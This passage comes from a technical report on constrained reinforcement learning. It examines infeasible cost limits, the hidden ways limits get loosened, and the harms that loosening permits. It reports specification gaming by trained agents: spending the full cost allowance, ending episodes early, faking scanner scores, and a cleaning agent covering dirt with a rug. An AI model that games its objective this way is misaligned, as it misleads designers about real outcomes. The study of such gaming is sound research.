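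A multiplier that levels off is better evidence, in this case that the limit can be met. Shmueli and Shperberg prove a bound on the average violation, which implies that the long-run average cost over training meets the limit if the multiplier grows more slowly than linearly. A policy that picks one of the training policies at random for each run is then feasible, or very close to it. In methods that give each starting state its own multiplier, each multiplier can be interpreted the same way.

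### Missed limits in Safety-Gymnasium

Failed training runs are weak evidence that a limit is impossible, even on standard benchmarks. Spoor and colleagues (October 2025, revised March 2026) carried out 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They used 2,000 runs to trace the reward–cost frontiers and the other 480 to compare three ways of setting the multiplier at two cost limits per task: the ordinary dual update, which they call gradient ascent; a PID update; and a fixed multiplier chosen to suit the limit.

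That makes 16 combinations of task and limit. In 12 of them, at least one method had an average cost above the limit. In 11 of those 12, another method met the same limit. The exception was PointGoal1, in which a simulated robot steers to a goal while avoiding hazards, at a limit of 25:

| Method | Cost at limit 10 | Return at limit 10 | Cost at limit 25 | Return at limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
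| Fixed multiplier | 8.49 | 5.80 | 25.48 | 23.80 |
| Gradient updates | 9.06 | 6.62 | 25.52 | 22.83 |
| PID updates | 27.47 | 22.34 | 30.84 | 24.73 |

A designer who trained only with a cost limit of 25 might well raise it after three such failures, even though gradient updates reached an average cost of 9.06 when the limit was 10.

The PID results at a limit of 10 are even more misleading. The average cost was 27.47, nearly three times the limit, and someone with no other result might easily have called the limit impossible. But the gains may have been too low. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with an integral gain of 0.0001. If the multiplier updates once per 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, and a constant violation of 17.5 would raise the multiplier by only about 3.

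With gradient updates, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduces the return from 22.83 to 6.62, a loss of 71 per cent. But a designer who needs an average cost of 25 doesn't have to give up that much return. Using the policies trained at 10 on about 3 per cent of episodes, and those trained at 25 on the rest, would bring the average cost down to 25 and leave a return of about 22.3. Another option is to train with a slightly stricter limit, which Spoor and colleagues suggest because individual seeds often break a limit that the average meets.

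Because the slope of the frontier can change within a task, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing methods at limits from both steep and flat parts of each frontier:

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 20 and 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 15 and 40 |
| PointButton1 | 50 and 150 |
| PointPush1 | 10 and 50 |
| HopperVelocity | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2dVelocity, HalfCheetahVelocity, AntVelocity | 5 and 400 |

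They stress that a steep slope doesn't mean the policy is harder to learn. The measured frontiers also depend on the learning algorithm. All the main runs used PPO, and preliminary runs with SAC produced differently shaped curves.

### Finding which limits conflict

When several limits can't all be met, the designer needs to know which ones conflict. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes the standard tool, the irreducible infeasible subsystem. This is a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, but removing any one of them makes the rest feasible. The deletion filter finds such a set by removing constraints one at a time and checking whether the remaining ones are feasible. It puts a constraint back only if the rest are feasible without it.

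Suppose the robot has a cost limit of 2.5 and a minimum reward of 3, which conflict, and may also take the direct route on at most half of its runs. The filter removes the limit on direct runs and leaves it out, because the other two constraints still conflict. It then tries removing the cost limit but restores it, because without it the robot can satisfy the reward requirement by going carefully. It also restores the reward requirement, because without it the robot can satisfy the cost limit by idling. The filter has identified these two constraints as the conflict, using one check per constraint. A Farkas certificate gives similar information, because a constraint with zero weight isn't used in the proof of infeasibility.

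*Algorithms for Finding Compatible Constraints in Receding-Horizon Control of Dynamical Systems* (2023) notes that finding the largest set of limits that can all be met together is NP-hard, so no known method solves this problem efficiently in general.

In a known CMDP, each check in the deletion filter is a linear programme. In deep reinforcement learning, each check is a training run, and only a success is conclusive. If the agent meets the remaining limits after one is removed, those limits are compatible. If it then fails with the full set, the removed limit may conflict with the others, or the full problem may just be harder to learn.

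Roy and colleagues ran into this difficulty in 2022 when they gave the Arena agent five limits. It could spend at most 40 per cent of its time off the ground, 10 per cent not looking at a marker, and 1 per cent each standing in lava, exceeding a speed limit and running low on energy. In separate runs of 3 million steps with only one limit per run, the agent met the limit and still learned to reach its goal. When they imposed all five together, for 10 million steps with five seeds, the agent met every limit but did not learn to reach its goal.

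The five limits were compatible with one another but appeared to conflict with the task. Roy and colleagues added a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes. The agent first learned to reach the goal while breaking other limits, then learned a policy that satisfied all six constraints, so none of the original five, such as the limits on speed and time in the lava, needed loosening.

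An extra constraint can never create a new feasible policy. It helped because it changed the route that training took. While the agent was ignoring its goal, the multiplier on the success constraint grew, and this pushed the agent out of a safe but useless policy that it would otherwise have had no reason to leave. Success is a sparse signal, however, since the agent gets it only on reaching the goal. In their best version, which they call a bootstrap constraint, Roy and colleagues also apply the success multiplier to the ordinary reward, which includes small amounts for progress. The reward's weight becomes

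max(λ_0, λ_6),

where λ_0 is its normalised weight and λ_6 is the multiplier on the success constraint. With this change, the agent learned the task much faster. A second learning algorithm, TD3, also satisfied all the constraints.

In the same paper, before using multipliers, Roy and colleagues tried fixed penalties for three of the five limits, those on the marker, the lava and the energy level. They tested every combination of seven weights per penalty, in 343 training runs of 3 million steps each. No run produced a policy that met the three limits and reliably reached the goal. The bootstrap agent, trained for 10 million steps, met all five limits and reliably reached the goal.

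## In what ways are limits loosened, and what is the case for doing it?

A designer whose agent keeps missing its limit can loosen the limit openly, by raising it or removing a cost. Capping the multiplier, slowing its updates, or changing what the cost counts can also weaken the limit, even though the number stays the same. Engineers sometimes make these changes for other reasons, such as keeping training stable, and may not realise that they have loosened the limit.

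### Changing the written limit

Raising the warehouse robot's limit from 1 to 2 makes the problem feasible, but the robot can then only idle. A designer who raises the limit in small steps until some policy meets it will stop near 2, before the robot can do anything useful. In practice, the designer probably keeps raising the limit until the reward looks acceptable too, so the limit depends partly on the reward even though it was meant to constrain the pursuit of reward.

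Some researchers choose the limit only after watching an unconstrained agent. Roy and colleagues report that *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) set limits for simulated robots by first running PPO without a limit to find the typical range of costs. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since a benchmark limit only has to be tight enough to matter and loose enough to meet. But a limit chosen this way reflects what the agent tends to do, which may have little to do with how much cost is acceptable. It can also still be impossible to meet. The warehouse robot's unconstrained cost is 9. A limit of half that, 4.5, is feasible, but a limit of a fifth, 1.8, is not. The designer can't learn this from the unconstrained run, but could from a run that only minimizes cost.

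Roy and colleagues avoid the preliminary run by using costs that are 1 when the agent shows a given behaviour and 0 otherwise. The limit is then a frequency, such as standing in lava at most 1 per cent of the time, so a designer can set it by deciding how often the behaviour is acceptable. The limit may still be impossible to meet, as was their requirement that the agent never touch the ground.

Another option is to start with a loose limit and tighten it in stages. If the robot's limit starts at 9 and is lowered slowly, the multiplier hovers around 1 until the limit reaches 3, then around 4 until the limit reaches 2, and then climbs without settling. The designer therefore sees how much reward is lost at each step. If the schedule reaches the nominal limit, the loosening was temporary. If it stops at the last limit that training met, the result is the same as raising the limit by hand, and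 the stopping point may reflect a weak training run rather than the environment.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, let the limit be chosen after training. They reverse the usual problem by minimising cost subject to a minimum reward. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target speed using as little power as possible. The policy received the target as an input and trained on random targets up to 0.5 metres per second, so a single network covered a range of limits. At the top target, its average penalty (power, plus an amount added whenever the legs hit the body) was 361 watts, compared with 143 for networks trained only for that speed. At 0.6 metres per second, outside the training range, the robot missed the target by 0.04 metres per second and the penalty rose to 774 watts.

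Dropping a cost altogether removes its limit, and the warehouse robot then takes the direct route. Engineers with several costs have an extra reason to drop one, because some methods easily handle only a single cost. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a tutorial for an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, lists difficulty with multiple costs among the drawbacks of the Lagrangian approach.

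Replacing separate limits with a single limit on the summed costs also loosens them. *e-COP* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) tests a navigation task with a limit of 10 on contact with hazards and 25 on contact with pillars, and keeps the two limits separate in its main runs. A single limit of 35 on the sum would permit a hazard cost of 35 as long as the agent avoided every pillar. The paper's appendix gives different limits, 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars, so the intended values are unclear.

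### What a cap on the multiplier does

A cap Λ changes the dual update to

λ ← min(Λ, max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))).

The limit d is still in the formula, but the agent is now solving a different problem. Training raises the Lagrangian by changing the policy and lowers it by changing the multiplier. For a fixed policy whose cost is above the limit, the Lagrangian is lowest when λ is as large as possible, which is Λ. For a policy below the limit, it is lowest at λ = 0. Therefore

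min over 0 ≤ λ ≤ Λ of L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Λ max(0, J_C(π) − d).

The capped learner is looking for the policy that maximises the right-hand side. Exceeding the limit is no longer forbidden and instead has a fixed price of Λ per unit. (The order of the two optimisations makes no difference in a small CMDP, because the Lagrangian is linear in both the state–action frequencies and λ, and both now have bounded ranges.)

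At the nominal limit of 1 with a cap of 3, idling scores 0 − 3 × 1 = −3, going carefully scores 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, and going direct scores 10 − 3 × 8 = −14. The robot therefore goes carefully, at a cost of 3. With a cap of 0.9, the scores are −0.9, 2.2 and 2.8, so it goes direct, at a cost nine times the nominal limit.

| Cap Λ | Policy | Cost | Reward | Raised limit with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
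| below 1 | direct | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| between 1 and 4 | careful | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| above 4 | idle | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When every policy exceeds the limit, the limit's exact value has no effect on the capped robot. The term Λd is then the same for every policy and cancels in any comparison. A limit of 0 or 1.9 would give the same behaviour as a limit of 1.

A cap on the multiplier can also loosen a limit that some policy meets. At a limit of 2.5, the robot needs a multiplier of 4. If the multiplier is capped at 3, the robot goes carefully on every run instead of idling on some, and its cost is 3, which exceeds the limit. At a limit of 6, it needs a multiplier of only 1, so the same cap has no effect. For the problem their algorithm solves at each update, Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the penalised and constrained versions have the same solutions if the penalty weights are large enough. Their proof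 starts from an optimal feasible policy and its multipliers, so it doesn't apply to impossible limits.

The earlier bound on the optimal multiplier implies that a cap above the range of rewards divided by the Slater margin never loosens a feasible limit. For the robot, rewards span 10, so a cap of 20 does not loosen any limit with a margin of at least 0.5. If the limit is impossible to meet, the same cap keeps the robot's cost within 10/20 = 0.5 of the minimum. A suitable cap also depends on the units of cost. If the designer divides all costs and limits by ten but leaves a cap of 3 unchanged, each original unit of cost is penalized by only 0.3, and the robot takes the direct route.

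Caps also have the advantage of preventing windup. When the designer raised the limit from 1 to 5 after 100 updates, the robot without a cap needed 44 more updates before it tried the direct policy again, while a robot with a cap of 3 needed 11.

### Caps in papers and software

Zhang and colleagues keep their multiplier between 0 and a maximum to stop it from growing too large. They report that removing the maximum doesn't appear to reduce performance greatly, as one would expect if the cost limits were feasible and the multiplier settled well below the maximum. They picked those limits after seeing an unconstrained agent's costs, so their experiments probably provide little evidence about impossible limits. Their formula for the best policy update also assumes that the current policy already meets the limit, which no policy can do if the limit is impossible. *CSPO* (2026) repeats this assumption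 in its account of the method.

Bohez and colleagues keep the logarithm of the multiplier λ in a fixed range and start it at the top. Because their limit is a floor on reward, λ is the weight on reward. They divide the objective by 1 + λ, so cost has weight 1/(1 + λ), and the cap on λ keeps this weight from falling below a small number ε. They don't give a value for ε, but if it were 0.01, the cap would be 99. They divide by 1 + λ to prevent the kind of instability that Roy and colleagues later saw in Arena, but only the cap limits how heavily a violation is penalized.

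In one of their experiments, a real robot arm had to move a cube to a target while keeping the cube visible to a camera at least 95 per cent of the time. Training at first put all the weight on visibility. The arm met the requirement after about 200 training steps, and the weights later shifted to about 80 per cent on reaching the target and 20 per cent on visibility. The cap therefore affected only the early part of training. If the obstacles had made 95 per cent impossible, the multiplier would have stayed at the cap, and the arm would have traded off visibility against reaching the target at a ratio nobody had chosen for that purpose.

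It can be hard to tell whether a piece of software caps the penalty multiplier. The update rule in OmniSafe's tutorial keeps the multiplier from falling below zero but sets no cap. However, the tutorial's code for the policy loss first passes the multiplier through the function lambda_range_projection, which the tutorial doesn't define. An engineer has to check the source code and settings of the installed version to find out whether there is a cap. The tutorial also tells the reader to raise the penalty until the policy satisfies the constraint. If the cost limit is impossible to meet, only a cap or the end of the run would stop the increase.

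Capping the multiplier also makes training curves harder to interpret. A multiplier that levels off may have reached its cap, so the engineer has to check whether the cost is still above the limit.

### Slowing the multiplier down

A small step size η temporarily limits the multiplier. If no policy's violation exceeds V, the multiplier is at most λ_0 + ηKV after K updates. This is why the warehouse robot with η = 0.001 was still moving carefully after 1,000 updates, when its multiplier had reached only 2.75. OmniSafe warns that a large learning rate or initial multiplier risks low reward, while a small one risks violations.

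If the step size shrinks fast enough during training, the cap is permanent. Suppose the step size starts at 0.1 and falls by 10 per cent after every update, so that all the steps add up to 1. The robot goes direct for two updates, which brings the multiplier to 1.52, and then goes carefully, with a violation of 2. The remaining steps add up to 0.81, so the multiplier approaches 1.52 + 1.62 = 3.14 and never reaches 4, the level at which the robot would idle.

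Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, adjust the step size automatically. Their method, MetaL, multiplies a fixed learning rate by exp(α) and tunes α. The algorithm first updates the multiplier, the critic and the policy on one batch of data. It then measures the critic's prediction error on a second batch, calculates how a slightly different α would have changed that error, and moves α in the direction that reduces it. They call the gradient with respect to α a meta-gradient because α controls another gradient update.

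They tested MetaL on simulated robots in four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. They varied the limits and the difficulty of meeting them, so that some combinations were what they call solvable and others were not. Each run lasted 20,000 episodes, with eight seeds per setting. They scored each method by its return minus 1,000 times its overshoot, which is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. This table averages over all settings:

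| Method | Return | Overshoot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Ordinary dual update | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |
| Fixed multiplier of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed multiplier of 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed multiplier of 10 | 385 | 0.18 | 209 |
| Fixed multiplier of 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |

MetaL keeps nearly all the unconstrained return with about half the overshoot, but its advantage over the ordinary update depends on the score's weight of 1,000 per unit of overshoot. MetaL earns 273 more return and has 0.07 more overshoot, so a designer who weighted overshoot at more than about 3,900 per unit would prefer the ordinary update. The fixed multipliers of 10 and 100 do badly on both return and overshoot. Beyond a certain point, a heavier penalty seems to have made learning worse without making the policy safer.

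The cart-pole runs show how MetaL softens a limit. When the limit was feasible, the multiplier's learning rate rose while violations were large and fell once the cost was near the limit. When the limit was infeasible, α fell even though the violations continued, and because the learning rate depends exponentially on α, it soon dropped close to zero. The multiplier then barely changed, and the agent maximised its return with a nearly fixed penalty on cost. The ordinary update exceeded the infeasible limit by less, but its return collapsed. On the easiest constraint settings, the two methods performed about equally well.

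MetaL adjusts its multiplier's learning rate to minimise the critic's prediction error, so no one chooses the value at which the multiplier stops. A value that makes returns easy to predict need not reflect how bad a violation is. Calian and colleagues also tried using the policy's loss, but kept the critic's because it gave the best results. A different loss would have softened the limits differently. In later methods, the designer decides in advance how much to penalise loosening a limit.

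### Changing what counts as cost

Suppose the warehouse designer counts a blocked aisle only when somebody is waiting to get through, which happens 40 per cent of the time. Idling now costs 0.8 instead of 2. If the other costs stay the same, the limit of 1 becomes feasible, and the robot can go carefully on one run in eleven. Its average cost by the original measure is still about 2.1. If blocking an aisle that nobody wants to use does no harm, the new cost is more accurate than the old one. But if the designer changed the definition only because training failed, the change has in effect raised the limit from 1 to about 2.1 without any record of the increase.

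Measuring the cost over a different period can have a similar effect. Bohez and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk with a floor of 0.9 on its average reward per step. It averaged 0.869 over whole episodes, which is below the floor, but 0.903 over the second half of each episode. They report both figures and explain that each episode begins with a balancing phase, which needs different control. A reader who saw only the second figure would conclude that the policy met the requirement. Neither figure tests the floor exactly, because during training it applied to discounted future reward.

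### Is the limit an estimate or a requirement?

The case for loosening is strongest when the limit was a guess. Calian and colleagues argue that designers often set limits wrongly, because the system is complex or because they cannot check the number before running the system. One of their examples is a product manager who wants to improve one metric without letting another drop by more than about X per cent, where X is often inaccurate and may be impossible to achieve. Another is a limit on a machine's energy use. Exceeding it wastes power, but the machine still does its job and may move faster or more smoothly. In cases like these, the designer can learn what is achievable only through training, so it would be odd to treat the first guess as binding afterwards.

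Keeping an impossible limit in place doesn't make the agent comply with it. The idle robot still exceeds the limit, and it moves no goods. If the robot is going to run anyway, every available policy will break the limit. Compared with idling, moving carefully adds one unit of cost and four of reward, and most warehouse managers would probably prefer that to an idle robot blocking the way.

But the robot could also stay switched off and incur zero cost. Its three actions don't include this option, and someone who regards the limit as a requirement would want it considered. Zhang and colleagues motivate their method with robots whose movements might hurt people nearby. If the cost counts injuries and training can't get it below the limit, then nobody has found a safe enough policy, and the robot should stay off until someone changes the robot, the task or the building. Calian and colleagues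 restrict their argument to violations that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

The two positions differ over what a failed training run is evidence of. A failure suggests that the minimum achievable cost is higher than the designer thought, but it isn't evidence of how much harm a unit of cost does. It therefore justifies a new limit only if the old one rested on a mistaken belief about what was achievable. The warehouse designer chose a limit of 1 on the assumption that idling was harmless, so that limit is worth reconsidering. If it had come from a fire regulation about blocked aisles, the same failure would be no reason to change it. The people who choose the limit are also often not the ones who bear the cost. In the warehouse, the designer's employer gets the reward, and the staff have to walk round the robot.

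Some limits are partly estimates and partly requirements. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest applying constrained training to language models, with a threshold on an automatic safety score that penalises violent content. The requirement that a model not produce such content may be firm, but the threshold is only an estimate of the score at which the scoring program starts to detect it. A good reason to loosen the threshold is that people have read the flagged outputs and found them harmless, not that the model has failed to meet it.

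Changing the environment can make the original limit achievable. Suppose the warehouse builds a parking bay where the robot can idle at no cost. The robot can then meet the limit of 1 by going carefully on one run in three and idling on the rest, for an average reward of 4/3. That is less than the reward of 4 it would earn if the designer raised the limit to 3 and built nothing. But because a policy now meets the original limit, the designer would need a different reason to raise it, namely that each extra unit of cost is worth accepting for another 4/3 of reward.

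## What behaviour does a loosened or dropped limit permit?

Loosening a cost limit permits some policies that the limit had ruled out, and training then selects among all the permitted policies by reward. The resulting harm depends on how the highest-reward policy uses the extra cost it is allowed, and on how well the cost measures the harm the designer cares about. One danger is specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend.

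### Spending the allowance

At a limit of 3, the warehouse robot goes carefully on every run. If the designer raises the limit to 6 to leave some room for bad luck, the best policy goes direct on half the runs. Its reward rises from 4 to 7, but its average cost is now exactly 6, which leaves no room for bad luck.

This happens wherever the reward–cost frontier is still rising. A policy with a cost below d can earn at most the frontier's reward at that cost, which is less than the reward at d, so the best policy has a cost of exactly d. The robot leaves part of its allowance unused only at limits above 9, where the frontier is flat.

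Replacing a strict limit with a penalty for breaking it has a similar effect. *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, cuts off all future reward with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses this method and notes that the best policy will generally still break the limit where the extra reward outweighs the expected loss of future reward.

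Trained agents can also use up the extra cost without earning much for it. Spoor and colleagues trained four simulated robots to move forward quickly under limits of 25 and 400. The cost is 1 for every step above a speed threshold, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. With the ordinary dual update, the averages over ten seeds were:

| Robot | Cost at limit 25 | Return at limit 25 | Cost at limit 400 | Return at limit 400 |
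|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 24.5 | 1,683 | 357.8 | 1,683 |
| Walker2d | 22.6 | 3,128 | 381.7 | 3,400 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.3 | 2,746 | 315.4 | 2,940 |
| Ant | 27.8 | 3,387 | 323.5 | 2,727 |

The robots broke the speed threshold 12 to 17 times as often under the looser limit, but the hopper's return didn't change, two other robots' returns rose by less than 10 per cent, and the ant's fell by about a fifth. Higher returns were possible. With a fixed multiplier, HalfCheetah averaged a return of 4,089 at a cost of 284, although its results varied widely between seeds. A likely reason for the unproductive speeding is that the multiplier can fall close to zero under the looser limit. Speeding then carries almost no penalty, even when it doesn't increase the return.

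Dropping a limit altogether can bring just as little extra reward. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plot the paths of one agent trained on reward alone and another trained under a limit. In a navigation task, the agent without a limit drives straight through hazards and reaches 33 goals in an episode, while the agent with a limit goes round most of the hazards and reaches 31. In another task, which requires circling a point, the agent without a limit spends the whole episode outside the permitted area.

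### Concentrating harm in a few runs

An average limit of 25 allows nine episodes with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 250. If the limit is d and all the cost falls in a fraction p of episodes, each of those episodes can have a cost of up to d/p. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses the case where p is 5 per cent. A limit of 25 would then allow a cost of 500 in each of those episodes, and raising the limit by 1 would allow another 20.

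The dual update does not prevent this. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that it responds only to average cost, so it treats two policies with the same average alike even if one is occasionally disastrous. They measure the danger with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. They run each trained policy for 100 fresh episodes and average the ten most costly.

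Five standard methods were tested on the navigation task PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 25. Three are Lagrangian versions of common learning algorithms. The other two are FOCOPS, by Zhang and colleagues, and CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017).

| Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
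| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO meets the limit on average, and the cost in its worst tenth of episodes is still more than five times the limit. These agents trained for one million steps, compared with 35 million in Spoor and colleagues' runs, so longer training might have lowered all the costs.

In a block-pushing task, one of Tetteh and Fleming's agents came very close to the pattern of nine harmless episodes and one bad one. Its average cost was 20, within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. Those episodes alone contribute 20.4 to the overall average, and costs can't be negative, so practically all of the agent's cost came from one episode in ten. Its return was about zero, so it gained nothing by incurring that cost.

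### Limits on the worst runs

The usual response is to limit CVaR instead of the average cost. Suppose the warehouse designer limits the average cost of the worst tenth of runs to 6. The robot can then go directly on 5 per cent of runs and carefully on the rest, because the worst tenth contains equal numbers of direct and careful runs and averages 6. Its average reward is 4.3, compared with 7 when the limit of 6 applies to the average cost of all runs.

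But loosening a tail limit can change behaviour abruptly. If the worst tenth of runs can cost at most 8.9 on average, the robot can go direct on just under a tenth of its runs. Raising the limit to 9 lets it go direct every time, because no run costs more than 9. A designer who might loosen a tail limit should also keep an average limit.

A tail limit of d is also harder to meet than an average limit of d, because the average cost of the worst tenth of runs is always at least the average cost of all runs. Switching to CVaR with the same d can therefore make a feasible limit infeasible.

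Experiments on controlling tail cost have given mixed results. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two earlier methods with CVaR limits violated their constraints less often than methods that limit the average. Tetteh and Fleming's controller, which penalises predicted tail cost, kept the worst tenth under 25 on every seed in three of four running and walking tasks. Ordinary Lagrangian methods trained with a stricter average limit also did this in single-seed runs, so a tail method may not be necessary.

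Nothing they tried worked on navigation tasks. On PointGoal1, they tried four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint, but as the penalties grew, return fell towards zero while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. They suggest that a tail limit is achievable when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. On a button-pressing task, only 7 per cent of their controller's episodes were safe. However, they succeeded only on locomotion tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so they can't separate this explanation from other differences between the tasks. As with any failed training run, the failures also don't prove that the tail limits were impossible to meet.

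Hou and colleagues take a less direct approach, training five networks to predict cost and penalising actions on which the predictions disagree, since disagreement may indicate rare events that the training data covers poorly. Across 175 runs in five tasks, no competing method had both a higher average return and a lower CVaR. They claim no safety guarantee. The multiplier on average cost also scales the disagreement penalty, so if a designer raises the limit on average cost until the multiplier falls to zero, both the ordinary penalty and the disagreement penalty disappear.

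### Moving harm into a dropped cost

Suppose the warehouse designer splits the robot's cost into two, one for blocked aisles and one for near misses with people:

| Action | Blocked aisles | Near misses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Direct | 1 | 8 | 10 |

The limits are 1.5 on blocked aisles and 1 on near misses. They conflict, because the robot can meet the blocked-aisle limit only by going direct on at least half its runs, which causes an average of at least 4 near misses.

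If the designer drops the near-miss limit, the robot takes the direct route every time and averages 8 near misses. Reward is only part of the reason, because the remaining limit, on blocked aisles, would force the robot to take the direct route on half its runs even if that route earned no reward. This limit reduces blocked aisles as intended, but it does so by increasing near misses, which no longer have a limit.

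The designer would have done better to drop the other limit. The robot would then go carefully on every run, keep to one near miss, and exceed the old limit on blocked aisles by only 0.5. Before dropping a limit, it is worth working out how the agent will behave under the remaining ones.

No published experiment appears to have dropped one of several limits and measured whether harm moved in this way. Older evidence suggests that agents cause harm their objective doesn't count. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), agents trained only to maximise reward performed well but tended to cause large side effects. Benchmarks can also leave a cost out from the start. In the block-pushing task of Tomilin and colleagues, the agent incurs a cost when it touches a hazard itself, but not when the block passes through one. A policy that pushed the block through every hazard would still count as safe, even if the block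 represented a fragile load.

### Exploiting the cost counter

Many benchmarks assign a cost of 1 to each step in a forbidden state, however serious the violation. A circling task in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, for example, assigns this cost to each step outside a boundary, so a limit of 25 restricts how long the agent stays outside but not how far it goes. Likewise, if a limit lets a robot exceed a speed threshold on 400 steps, the cost is the same however far the robot exceeds it. If the worst forbidden state does harm h per step, raising the limit by 1 permits up to h more harm.

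Total cost can also hide how violations occur. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, show two paths with similar total costs, one where the agent spends eight consecutive steps in a forbidden zone and another where it never spends more than three consecutive steps there. They propose measuring the longest unbroken violation as a fraction of the episode. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) supplements its 0-or-1 costs with the average distance by which the plant exceeds its operating limits.

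Designers can also build severity into the cost itself. Tomilin and colleagues do this in a walking task, where the cost grows with how far a foot lands inside a hazard. But a more detailed cost can make learning worse. *AutoCost* (2023) tested a cost that penalised the agent for every step closer to the nearest hazard. With CPO, this quickly produced policies with no violations but reduced their reward. The other handmade costs the paper tested also failed to combine zero violations with satisfactory reward.

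Total cost also depends on how long an episode lasts. Suppose a hopping robot exceeds its speed threshold from the first step and falls over after 25 steps. Its total cost is 25, which meets a limit of 25, even though it was speeding the whole time. Eckel and colleagues warn that agents in the hopping task might learn to end episodes early, but don't show that any did.

*OmniSafe* (2023), the paper that introduced the software library, tests some methods that stop an episode once the cost passes a set level. Several of their reported costs are exactly 25.00 because counting stopped there, so these figures don't show that the policies can keep to the limit. A robot running one of these policies might do much more harm where nothing switched it off.

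One remedy is to penalise ending an episode early. In one task in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, an agent that falls over ends the episode and loses 10 units of reward, and Tomilin and colleagues add a cost for falling in their walking task. Another remedy is to report the share of time spent in violation, which would be 100 per cent for the hopping robot. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* reports this share.

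### Choosing the limit by a success score

When a designer loosens a limit until the reward looks acceptable, the agent may reach that reward by gaming it. Suppose the warehouse measures success by counting parcels that pass a scanner, and the target score is 6. The robot's options for delivering parcels are the same as before, so it needs a limit of 5 to score 6 by delivering them. But suppose it can also carry one parcel back and forth past the scanner, which scores 8, has a cost of 5 and delivers nothing.

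At a limit of 3, the best policy is still to go carefully, which scores 4 and makes four deliveries. At a limit of 4, the best policy goes carefully on half its runs and games the scanner on the other half. Its average score is 6, so the designer stops loosening the limit, but the average number of real deliveries has fallen from four to two.

Gaming also makes the required loosening look smaller than it is. The robot reaches the target at a limit of 4 instead of 5, so the designer may conclude that only a small concession was necessary. The same bias affects any search over limits, random seeds or penalty settings, because the first run to reach the target is more likely to be one with an inflated score.

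The obvious safeguard is to judge each new limit by a measure the agent isn't trained on, such as the number of parcels that arrive. No published experiment appears to have tested how often this way of choosing limits selects a policy that games its score.

### The cleaning robot that covered the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a 5 × 5 grid, with four patches of dirt and a bin, in which gaming is easy to count. The agent can move, pick up one patch at a time and take it to the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that look clean, so covering a patch raises the sensor's score by 1, just as picking it up does. The true score counts only patches that reach the bin.

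Osei first ran two handwritten policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that covered dirt averaged a sensor score of 24.0 and a true score of 0. A policy that took dirt to the bin averaged a sensor score of 23.9 and a true score of 3.6. Training on the sensor score therefore gives an agent almost no incentive to take dirt to the bin instead of covering it, and covering is much easier to learn because it takes a single action.

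A neural network trained for 500 episodes on the sensor's score learned to cover dirt. In its final run of 40 steps, it covered two patches and scored 23 on the sensor, but its true score was 0. A second agent received a penalty of 2 for each patch it covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. Both agents received small bonuses for moving towards dirt or the bin. The second agent also scored 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

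The cost in this environment measures the gap between the two scores exactly. Let the proxy total be the rise in the sensor's score during an episode, the true total the number of deliveries, and the cost total the number of gaming events, meaning patches covered or still in hand at the end. Then

proxy total = true total + cost total.

The proof works by counting what each patch of dirt adds to the proxy, true and cost totals. Covering a patch adds 1 to the proxy total and 1 to the cost total. Picking one up adds 1 to the proxy total, plus 1 to the true total if the agent delivers it or 1 to the cost total if it doesn't. A patch the agent never touches adds nothing to any total.

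Now suppose a hard cap keeps the cost total at or below K in every episode. Rearranging the identity gives

true total = proxy total − cost total ≥ proxy total − K.

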